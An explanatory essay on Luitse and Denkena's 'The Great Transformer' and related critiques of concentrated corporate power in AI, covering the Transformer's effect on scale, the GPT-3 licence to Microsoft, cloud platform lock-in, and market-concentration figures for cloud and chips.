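# Luitse and Denkena's "The Great Transformer" and the Debate over Concentrated Power in AI

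## What is the "Great Transformer" argument?

*The great Transformer* (2021) is an article about large language models by the media scholars Dieuwertje Luitse and Wiebke Denkena in the journal *Big Data & Society*. These models are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Luitse and Denkena argue that the models strengthen the technology companies that own the compute to build them. Compute is computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, and developers need it both to train a model and to run it.

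The article is about the political economy of AI. Political economy is the study of who owns and controls production, and the power this gives them. In AI, the main questions are who owns the chips, data centres and trained models, and on what terms others can use them. Competition authorities are interested in the answers, as are advocates of compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development.

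The account given here rests on the article's abstract and on later works that quote it or build on it. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design that allowed developers to spread training over many chips at once. Most large language models now use it.
2. Developers found that larger models did better, and began to compete on size.
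3. That competition favoured companies that already owned compute on a large scale.
4. Those companies and their partners then sold access to the models, and outside developers and researchers came to depend on them.

### The dispute at Google

A dispute over a research paper prompted the article. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company. Luitse and Denkena write that critical research on large language models "led Google to fire" her, though Google gives a different account.

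Both accounts begin with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models that Gebru wrote with colleagues inside and outside Google. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet company standards. According to Dean's email, which Dice (2020) reproduced, Gebru replied that she would settle a date for her departure unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted in reviewing the paper and sharing their exact feedback. Dean treated this as a resignation and told staff that the company accepted it.

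Gebru says she did not offer to resign immediately. According to Data Center Dynamics, she told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if there was none, she would resign after an appropriate time. Google accepted at once and cut off her accounts. She also said the company had pushed her out over an internal email about its lack of commitment to diversity, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*.

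"Fire" is Gebru's word for what happened, and the abstract's one-line account leaves out the diversity email. This matters less to the argument about corporate power than it might seem, because nobody disputes that Google asked its own researcher to withdraw a paper criticizing a technology it was using in its products. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Luitse and Denkena took the controversy as a sign of growing corporate influence over AI research and set out to explain where that influence came from.

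### Why the Transformer made size pay

Their explanation starts with a technical change. Before 2017, the leading systems for translation and language modelling were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The network computes each new summary from the previous one and the current word, so it cannot start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, and extra chips do not shorten the wait. Developers could process several sentences at once, but long sentences filled up the memory and limited how many.

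Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary. In their design, the Transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of one word with the keys of all the words, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sentence at once the formula is

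Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. Within this calculation no word has to wait for the result of another. What remains is mostly large matrix multiplication, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that the researchers used, do that very fast.

The gain is a reduction in the number of operations that must happen one after another. In a recurrent layer, that number grows in proportion to n, the number of words in the sentence, while in a Transformer layer it stays fixed. A Transformer layer can also do less work in total. Its work grows roughly with n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer, where d is now the length of the list of numbers that represents a word. With 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, the length used in the standard 2017 model, that comes to about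 1.3 million against 13 million. On very long texts, where n is greater than d, the Transformer layer does more work than the recurrent one.

All this applies to training, when the complete text is already available. A Transformer writing new text still produces it one piece at a time, because each piece depends on the ones before it. Serving customers also takes compute, a need the 2017 design did not eliminate.

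For the 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, which was modest hardware. They trained the standard model in twelve hours and a larger version in three and a half days. The larger model beat every earlier system at translating English into German by more than two points on BLEU, the usual score for machine translation. The standard model also outperformed GNMT, an earlier system, with about a seventh of the calculations. The researchers presented their models as needing less computation than earlier ones, and they put their code online for anyone to use.

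By itself, the Transformer made good language models cheaper, and a university department could have owned the machine used to train it. The argument that it concentrated power also assumes that developers would spend the savings on ever larger models and that larger models would keep performing better. Luitse and Denkena link the Transformer to this growth when they write that it "started the race for ever bigger models". There was good evidence for the assumption at the time. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, observed a strong correlation between the size of models and their scores on many popular benchmarks. Riedl (2020) concluded in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* that universities could no longer compete on this basis.

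The argument assumes that performance keeps improving as models grow, which the transformer's design does not guarantee. If the gains had stopped at models that eight GPUs could train, the transformer would probably have spread language technology among many organisations. Because the gains continued, companies could achieve much of their progress by buying more chips. This led to the compute divide, the gap between the few organisations that can afford large-scale compute and everyone else.

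### GPT-3 and the two kinds of access

Luitse and Denkena's main case is GPT-3, the language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI did not own a data centre that could train it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, GeekWire reported, and then built one of the world's top supercomputers for OpenAI's exclusive use. The supercomputer was part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which consists of data centres and software that Microsoft rents out as a service. Azure's main rivals are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. In three years, the hardware used to train state-of-the-art models had gone from one machine with eight chips to a custom-built supercomputer.

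In June 2020 OpenAI opened its first commercial product, an API. This interface lets outside developers build applications that send text to a model and get text back, without seeing the model or having a copy of it. By September tens of thousands of people and firms had applied for access, and OpenAI planned to charge for it.

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI and Microsoft both announced a licence for GPT-3, but they described it differently. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had "agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for their own products and services" and that API customers would notice no change. Its announcement does not use the word "exclusive", whereas Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license GPT-3".

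Under Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3, other companies could still send requests through the API, but only Microsoft and OpenAI had access to the code and the underlying technical advances, as GeekWire explained. Microsoft could therefore inspect the model, alter it and build it into its own software. Other companies could only pay to use its output, and because Azure hosted the API, their requests also ran on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft and OpenAI have since revised their relationship, but these were the terms when Luitse and Denkena wrote their paper.

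Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that the deal "democratizes AI technology" and would make the platform available to researchers, hobbyists and businesses. It did widen access in one sense, since somebody with no chips and little knowledge of mathematics could now use the largest language model in the world. Riedl used a more demanding definition, under which democratising AI means making it possible for everyone to create AI systems. This requires easy-to-use tools as well as access to models, algorithms and computing resources. An API is easy to use but gives people very little of that access.

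Riedl also described what customers of an API give up. Anyone could download earlier models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT and run them on a machine with one GPU. Developers now call such models open-weight because their trained parameters are available to download. OpenAI could not take back a copy of GPT-2, but it could switch off access to GPT-3 or decide which uses to allow. It would also see customers' inputs and outputs, so it could learn which products worked and offer them itself. Riedl raised these as risks and had no cases of OpenAI doing any of them.

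GPT-3 was also too big to run on a single computer and hard to move even to another company's cloud, so publishing its parameters would have helped mainly those who had a cluster of machines to run them on. This part of the case fits the article's argument best, because the dependence comes from the hardware and would have remained even under a more generous licence.

Opinion in the field was divided. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who thought GPT-3 was "just scaling up pre-existing technology" and not a fundamental advance, defended the deal. He argued that OpenAI had become more commercial to compete with the corporate laboratories, and that Microsoft was better equipped to do the licensing. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's motives, but it also supports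 most of Luitse and Denkena's case, since it describes a field where a non-corporate laboratory has to go to a large company for the means to keep up. Greg Gottesman, whose Seattle start-up studio was building several prototypes on GPT-3 and was delighted with them, hoped "that the platform will remain open", though API customers have little control over whether it does.

### Model owners as rentiers

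"The Great Transformer" describes large language models as "vehicles of power" and argues that command over compute, data and expertise "solidifies these companies' role as rentiers in the political economy of AI" (quoted in Chaudhary and Penn, *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, 2024). A rentier lives off an asset that others must pay to use, as a landlord does. Here the assets are the model and the data centre, and the rent is the API fee. The word "solidifies" suggests that the companies already had this role, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google were indeed renting out servers long before they rented out language models.

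A language model suits this business better than earlier AI did. Bernhard Rieder, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains why in a contribution to van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2024), *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*. Cloud companies used to build a separate service for each common or lucrative task, such as content moderation or fraud detection, and each needed its own data and specialists. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The initial cost is colossal, but one model can support a very large number of products. The abstract of "The Great Transformer" describes large language models as "infrastructural components" for AI research and development because others build on them. Rieder cautions that success is not assured, because much of the laborious work on particular fields may still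 be necessary.

The GPT-3 case is not enough to justify the word "rentier". Every request to a large model costs money to run, so part of any API fee covers electricity, chips and engineers, as it would in a perfectly competitive market. Economists use "rent" to mean what the owner can charge beyond those costs because customers have no alternative. In 2020 there were hardly any alternatives to GPT-3, so the charge of rent-seeking was at least plausible. But the size and duration of the rent depend on how quickly rivals and open-weight models appear, and we can learn little about that from an exclusive licence to one model.

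### How the cloud platforms hold their customers

The 2021 article attributes the companies' power mainly to their ownership of compute. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, examines how that power operates in their products. The study covers AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud from January 2017 to April 2021. Together, the three had 68% of the world market for cloud computing. The study period begins in the year Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, proclaimed a shift from a "mobile first to an AI first world", and ends just before the boom in foundation models.

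The platforms are after what she calls infrastructural power, which is the power to set the conditions under which others build and use AI, by owning the systems they depend on. An AWS outage on 13 June 2023 gives some idea of this dependence. It disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit, as *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) recounts.

Luitse retrieved the companies' old product pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, searched their corporate blogs for posts on AI and machine learning, and added press releases and some media and industry reports. From the product pages she reconstructed what each company had launched, when, and at which level of its cloud: rented hardware at the bottom, tools for building models in the middle, and finished models on top. She then read the posts and press releases closely for the strategy behind the launches. She identified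 three mechanisms from this analysis.

The first is vertical integration, in which a company ties together its products at different levels. Google developed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which outside developers could use during the period of the study only by renting it through Google Cloud. Google also maintains TensorFlow, a free, open-source framework for building models, and optimised it for TPUs. A team that uses TensorFlow therefore has a reason to rent TPUs, and the longer it stays, the more time, money and computation it would need to switch. Amazon did something similar with its Inferentia and Trainium chips, which customers could use only through Amazon's own development tools.

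Complementary innovation means using the same core technology to enter other industries. Amazon used sensors and machine learning to monitor the conveyor belts in its warehouses, then sold the system to manufacturers as Amazon Monitron, advertising it as the technology from its own fulfilment centres. Luitse infers that such products enable AWS to shape how AI enters manufacturing. They may, but companies have long sold tools they first made for themselves. Whether Monitron gave Amazon any power over a factory depends on who else was selling such systems, and we can't determine that from product pages.

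The last mechanism is abstraction, which packages complicated operations into simple commands. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning Designer let people who could not program build a model by dragging datasets and ready-made components across a screen. But they could not rewrite the components or check how they worked, and they had to run the finished model on a Microsoft service. Abstraction is indispensable to computer science, as Luitse acknowledges, and hidden code alone would be weak evidence of a bid for power. The hosting requirement is stronger evidence, because it kept customers on Azure without making the tool easier to understand.

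These findings change the 2021 argument somewhat. Luitse concludes that the companies seek power both through the compute divide and through bundles of tools that cover the whole process of building and running a model. Cheaper chips would loosen the platforms' hold on developers if it came only from scarce compute. But a customer whose data and code are in one company's system, and whose staff are trained to use it, may stay even when compute elsewhere is cheap.

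Luitse is careful to say that the platforms "attempt to" exercise infrastructural power. Her sources include product pages and press releases, which companies write to sell things. She notes that the terms of control are likely to be in contracts that such documents do not reveal, and that her sources do not allow her to analyse violations of antitrust law. She does document a set of products designed to be easier to adopt than to leave. Finding out how many customers are stuck, and what it costs them, would require the contracts, the prices and the records of customers who tried to switch.

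## How does the argument compare with "Stochastic Parrots", Whittaker and AI Now?

Luitse and Denkena's paper appeared in 2021, as did two related critiques. "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw, came out in March. In the autumn, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google research manager, published an essay on how technology companies had captured academic research on AI. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a study of compute in 2023.

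These critics share concerns about large models and large companies, but they were reading each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Whittaker co-founded AI Now and cites "Stochastic Parrots", and the AI Now study cites Whittaker. Their disagreements are more useful because they help separate the argument about corporate power from other complaints about AI.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the costs of scale

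*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether language models can be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and by 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many. The paper also explains why this growth came with the Transformer and not earlier. Adding parameters had done little for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, whereas Transformers kept improving as developers gave them more parameters and text. The "Great Transformer" argument depends on this point, because otherwise the race for size could have started with any earlier design.

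"Stochastic Parrots" cites estimates by Strubell and colleagues that training a Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The model was the larger of the two Transformers from 2017, but the 284 tonnes include a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many variants of a network to find a better one. Training BERT's standard version once took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. The 284-tonne figure is therefore better evidence of how wasteful the search for small improvements could be than of what a normal training run emits. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that such a search cost about $150,000 in compute for each extra 0.1 points of BLEU in English-to-German translation.

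Bender and colleagues ask who benefits from large language models and who suffers the environmental damage. People in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Bender and colleagues also say that high costs "erect barriers to entry" and limit who can contribute to research. This is the closest they come to Luitse and Denkena's argument, but they do not examine who owns the data centres.

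"Stochastic Parrots" gives much more space to training data than "The Great Transformer" does. To build the dataset for GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection, so the same slant could carry over. The developers of the dataset behind Switch-C dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, but they include "twink", and the filter would have removed many pages that gay people wrote for each other.

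Developers can find some of these problems by testing a finished model. Researchers had already shown that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. But testers have to know which groups to check for, and the automatic tools they use to score "toxicity" have their own biases. Bender and colleagues therefore want developers to know what is in the data before training. Otherwise developers can end up with what they call "documentation debt", where nobody documented a dataset at the start and it is now too large to document.

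"Stochastic Parrots" gives some examples of harm that are more closely related to model size than others. In 2017, before the models the paper is about, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent but wrong output like this is dangerous from a system of any size. The paper's privacy example fits its thesis better, because researchers had found it easier to extract personal information from larger models than from smaller ones.

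"Stochastic Parrots" also warns about the direction of research. About 26% of the papers it sampled from three language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. It argues that much of the field was testing how well such models did on language understanding, when the models did not understand language at all. In its view, this took time away from methods that need less data and could serve more languages.

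"Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps that researchers can take, such as budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much data as the budget covers, reporting energy use, consulting the people a system might hurt, and imagining how a project could fail before starting it. This advice assumes that researchers are free to follow it, but Google's treatment of the paper suggests that its own researchers were not entirely free to do so.

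The title of "Stochastic Parrots" has drawn more argument than any other part of the paper. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. It reasons that a model trained only on text is exposed to the forms of language but never to what they refer to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, sets out four challenges to this view. One is that the argument may be too broad, since it would seem to rule out understanding in anything that learns by recognising patterns. Another is that models trained on ordinary language turned out to be able to write computer code without being explicitly trained to, though this is less surprising given how much code there is in text from the web. A third is that the models contain structured knowledge, which is hard to reconcile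 with haphazard stitching.

The critics now seem to have the stronger case. Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which models failed once researchers removed misleading clues from the test questions, but those experiments involved BERT and its contemporaries, so they cannot settle what later systems do. Even sympathetic writers have become more careful with the phrase. In *on flocks*, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, which string many model calls together to carry out a task. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy" and points to updates that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell published the same year. The web address of Mitchell's update contains the words "no, AI is not a stochastic parrot".

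The argument about data and cost does not depend on the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a rebuttal whose subtitle urges science not to follow Gebru and Bender, still credits them with asking whether ever bigger models are the best direction for the field. It also accepts that alternatives exist and that careless use of the models can do harm.

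### Whittaker on the capture of research

Whittaker (2021) makes a more sweeping claim in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She writes that the celebrated advances of the previous decade "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques" and came mainly from data and compute that a few corporations held. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, her account starts in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs.

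Whittaker is mainly interested in what this does to universities. Companies pay for research on large models, which raises its prestige. The research needs data and cloud computing that academics cannot afford, so they depend on companies to donate them. Academics who want to succeed in the field therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies, and criticising them publicly becomes risky. Biometric Update reports that her examples include PhD programmes with industry sponsors, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness" in AI. She also objects to Stanford University's term "foundation models", which she sees as a new name that separates large language models from earlier criticism of them.

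Whittaker's essay compares the tech industry's influence on AI research with the Cold War, when the US military funded much of American science. She argues that the military's dominance shaped what academics found and led to reprisals against dissenters. She cites a 1992 news report that the Army had accused a critic of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme of falsifying credentials. As a present-day example, she cites a 2020 report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers about AI.

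The parallel is limited because technology companies compete, and a researcher who annoys Google can in principle ask Microsoft for money, whereas there was only one Pentagon. But competition between funders helps less when they all sell the same kind of product, because none of them gains much from research showing that it is harmful or overrated. The examples show that pressure exists, but measuring how often it changes published findings would require comparing the results of industry-funded and independent research.

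If critics lose their funding or jobs, the public and lawmakers lose information about AI when they most need it. Whittaker therefore wants academics and technology workers to speak openly about the bias that industry money introduces and to organise to protect each other from retaliation. Gebru instead founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, with $3.7 million from foundations. The money pays for independent researchers but not for training a large model.

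A software blogger who broadly sympathises with Whittaker's essay raises objections to it in a 2025 post of the same title, *The steep cost of capture*. The post points out that ChatGPT, the best-known product of the boom, came from OpenAI and not from Google or Amazon, and that Anthropic and Mistral also assembled the compute, data and staff to build leading models. To the blogger this looks less like monopolists protecting their position than like old and new companies racing to sell an expensive technology. The post concedes, however, that new companies do nothing to reduce researchers' dependence on industry, which is Whittaker's main point.

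The blogger's other objection draws on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their systems, but Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation have worked better in the long run. If he is right, using more computation was itself the better idea, so large models are not a distraction from better ideas. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that companies merely repackaged old algorithms. But it doesn't ease the worry about concentration, because a field where computation matters more than ingenuity will favour whoever can buy the most computation.

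### AI Now and the supply chain behind the cloud

New companies could enter the field, but the three discussed in *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) relied on established companies for money or computing power. OpenAI's need for compute pushed it to add a for-profit arm and led to a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider. Anthropic took $300 million from Google and then agreed a deal worth up to $4 billion with Amazon. DeepMind had sold itself to Google years earlier, mainly because of the cost of compute.

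The arrangement usually begins when a start-up needs compute but has no customers yet. A cloud company offers it free credits or a large discount, often together with an investment and sometimes before the start-up has launched a product. The start-up then builds on that company's cloud. Runway, which makes AI video tools, had preferred Amazon's cloud until Google invested in it. The investment was part of what Vipra and Myers West describe as an established practice of turning start-ups into cloud customers.

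Start-ups did have some choice of cloud provider. Several chose Oracle, a much smaller one, partly because it did not compete with them in AI. Their wish to avoid depending on a rival is good evidence for the concern behind the "Great Transformer" argument.

The larger contribution of Vipra and Myers West is to follow the supply chain further back, to companies that hardly figure in an account centred on GPT-3 and Microsoft:

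- **Chip design.** Nvidia's chips were at least a year ahead of the competition. Programmers also knew its software, CUDA, better than any other, and many tools for training models relied on it. A developer who switched to another company's chips had to do more programming or hire rarer specialists.
- **Chip fabrication.** Nvidia does not make its own chips. Only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could produce the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, and it could decide whose orders came first. A new factory costs more than $20 billion.
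- **Factory equipment.** Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

This complicates the picture of cloud companies as landlords, because they also depend on others for compute. Microsoft's 2023 annual report listed the availability of GPUs as a business risk, and the company was reportedly rationing them among its own teams. Nvidia had reasons to limit the power of its biggest customers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all designing chips to replace its own. It gave early access to the H100 to CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining business, and invested $100 million in the company. CoreWeave borrowed another $2.3 billion against its chips, and Microsoft ended up renting GPUs from it. Owning compute still gives cloud companies power, but they share it with their suppliers.

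Vipra and Myers West also use an idea from the computer scientist Sara Hooker to explain why the field kept building large models. She coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software available at the time. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades and started to win it once researchers had suitable chips and enough data. Hooker expects ideas that do not suit the dominant hardware to become more expensive to pursue, because chips are becoming more specialised.

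In the leading chips of 2023, calculating speed had improved faster than memory speed. Nvidia's H100 could do over six times as many operations per second as its predecessor, but could move data in and out of memory only 1.65 times as fast. Enlarging a model increases the amount of calculation faster than the demand for memory, so large models make better use of such chips. Large models also bring in customers to fill the data centres on which cloud companies had already spent heavily.

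The Transformer is a good candidate for a lottery winner because it suits GPUs so well. But calling it one implies that a different idea might have done equally well on different chips, which is very hard to test because nobody has spent comparable sums on the losing ideas.

Some of AI Now's evidence also reflects the chip shortage of 2023. A shortage leads to waiting lists and rationing even in a competitive market, and it can end when production catches up. The dependence on TSMC and ASML is more lasting, because a competitor would need many billions of dollars and years of specialised experience, no matter how high chip prices rose.

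AI Now's case also covers more than compute. In its landscape report of April 2023, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West count data and skilled labour among the resources that large companies control, and AI Now published pieces on the companies' data advantage and climate impact at the same time. Vipra and Myers West explain how data could matter more as compute becomes more widely available. Companies that cannot outspend each other on chips will look for better data, and Google has data from YouTube, Gmail and Google Drive. If they are right, large companies would keep some of their advantage even if compute became cheap.

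### Where the critiques part ways

| Critique | Main concern | Source of the problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The great Transformer* | Others come to depend on a few model owners | A design that rewarded size, combined with unequal access to compute | Raises questions about monopoly and dependence |
| Bender and colleagues | Bias, pollution and misdirected research | Models and datasets too large to justify or document | More careful research and smaller, documented datasets |
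| Whittaker | Companies shape what the public knows about AI | Academics need corporate data, compute and money | Open criticism and collective protection for critics |
| Vipra and Myers West | A few companies control who can build AI | Bottlenecks from chip factories to cloud platforms | Competition law, with limits on data collection |

The sharpest disagreement is over technology. Whittaker plays down technical breakthroughs, while Luitse and Denkena credit one design with starting the race. Some of the evidence supports Luitse and Denkena by showing that technique mattered. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match a 2012 model by a factor of 44. Vipra and Myers West report that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have given a factor of only 11 over the same period.

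On the other hand, the compute used to train the largest models grew 300,000-fold in six years, according to a figure in Bender and colleagues. Algorithmic improvements on the scale OpenAI measured could not have made up for being unable to pay for that much compute. The two positions are compatible because the Transformer was a real invention and was worth most to companies with plenty of chips.

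If one design caused the concentration, another that works well on modest hardware could reverse it. Whittaker's version is more pessimistic, because the companies with the most compute could take over the new design as well. Vipra and Myers West also lean towards pessimism, expecting that if an entirely new kind of computing emerged, the companies that already dominate would probably have paid for it.

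"Stochastic Parrots" differs more from the 2021 article than their shared history suggests. It argues that much of the apparent progress was an illusion, which readers create when they see meaning in fluent text. The argument about concentration doesn't need this claim and is stronger if the models are good, because a model's owner gains power over businesses only if the model is useful enough for them to build on. Later improvements in AI therefore count against the parrot analogy and, if anything, make dependence on the owners a more serious concern.

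The remedies don't substitute for each other either. A company could document all its training data and still be the only place to rent the finished model. If a competition authority split a company into ten, all ten could go on training their models on the same undocumented web pages.

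## Has AI become as concentrated as the critics said?

AI is more concentrated in some parts of the industry than in others. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. The cloud market is slightly less concentrated than it was in 2023. Several developers now have leading language models, whereas GPT-3 had hardly any competition in 2020.

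### The price of entry

In 2023 Vipra and Myers West collected estimates of the cost of training large models. GPT-3's final training run cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million in compute. The final run for GPT-4, its 2023 successor, may have cost about $50 million, and the total was probably over $100 million because developers also need compute for trial and error beforehand.

Public data on how companies train their best models has become scarce since then, so most newer figures cover hardware or whole companies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on 500 machines. The fastest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. The cost of the leading machines had roughly doubled every year since 2019.

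A company trains many models on such a machine, so the $7 billion isn't comparable with GPT-4's $100 million. Developers can rent computing power instead, but that is also expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those sums cover research and serving customers as well as training.

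Universities and governments have fallen far behind companies in computing power. Companies' share of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast each year, while the leading public ones became 1.9 times as fast. At those rates, the ratio between their speeds grows almost sixfold in five years. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. These figures strongly support the critics' claim about the compute divide, at least as it affects public research.

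### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five largest American data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any compute they rented abroad.

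The companies that own the most AI chips don't use all of them to build leading models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half.

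That may not last. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold worldwide. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this calculation a naïve illustration. It assumes that chipmakers and investors can keep up, which they may not.

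Nvidia still supplies most of the chips for four of the five hyperscalers. The exception is Google, which gets about three quarters of its compute from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Nvidia also depends on its largest customers, since the top four or five bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia therefore has reason to fear losing one of them, even when its chips are scarce.

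### Measuring the cloud market

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). For a market in which n companies have percentage shares s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large companies more weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal companies score 2,000 and six score about 1,667. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold dates from 1982, but the 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500 before the 2023 guidelines restored it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to the law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

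In early 2023, AWS had 32% of the cloud market, Azure 23% and Google Cloud 10%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,653 (1,024 + 529 + 100). Smaller companies shared the other 35%, and small shares add little when squared (Oracle's 5% adds 25 points). The total was therefore close to today's threshold but probably under it.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists the latest shares from the market-research company Synergy as 26% for AWS, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. The same sum of squares is now 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293. Adding the 18 smaller companies that Haranas lists raises it only to about 1,360.

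So the cloud market has moved away from the threshold, almost entirely because Amazon lost share. Microsoft's share fell from 23% to 19% partly because Synergy reclassified some Azure revenue as software in 2024 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, 2024), so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if Microsoft still had 23%, the three companies would contribute 1,461, less than in 2023.

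The trend is also less steady than a comparison of two dates suggests. The three companies' combined share rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and then fell back to 61%.

The definition of the market matters more than any of this. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy put AWS at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%, which together contribute 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The research company Omdia put AWS at 32% and the three together at 66%, as reported in ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending hit $102.6 billion in Q3 2025* (2025). Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gives Google 11%, which leaves about 23% for Microsoft and brings the contribution to 1,674 points. The two results differ by more than 250 points, even though both companies were measuring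 roughly the same thing.

Bigger changes of definition produce much bigger differences:

| Market | Companies counted | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services worldwide, late 2026 | AWS, Microsoft, Google | 1,293 |
| The same, without Chinese providers | AWS, Microsoft, Google | About 1,600 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Five hyperscalers | At least 1,150 |
| Making the most advanced chips, 2023 | TSMC | 4,900 to 6,400 |
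| Machines for printing those chips, 2023 | ASML | 10,000 |

The second row leaves out Chinese providers, which have about 10% of the market Synergy measures, on the assumption that few Western businesses would rent from them. The third is a minimum because it assumes that the four hyperscalers other than Google own equal amounts. The fourth uses Vipra and Myers West's estimate that TSMC took 70–80% of the revenue from the most advanced chips.

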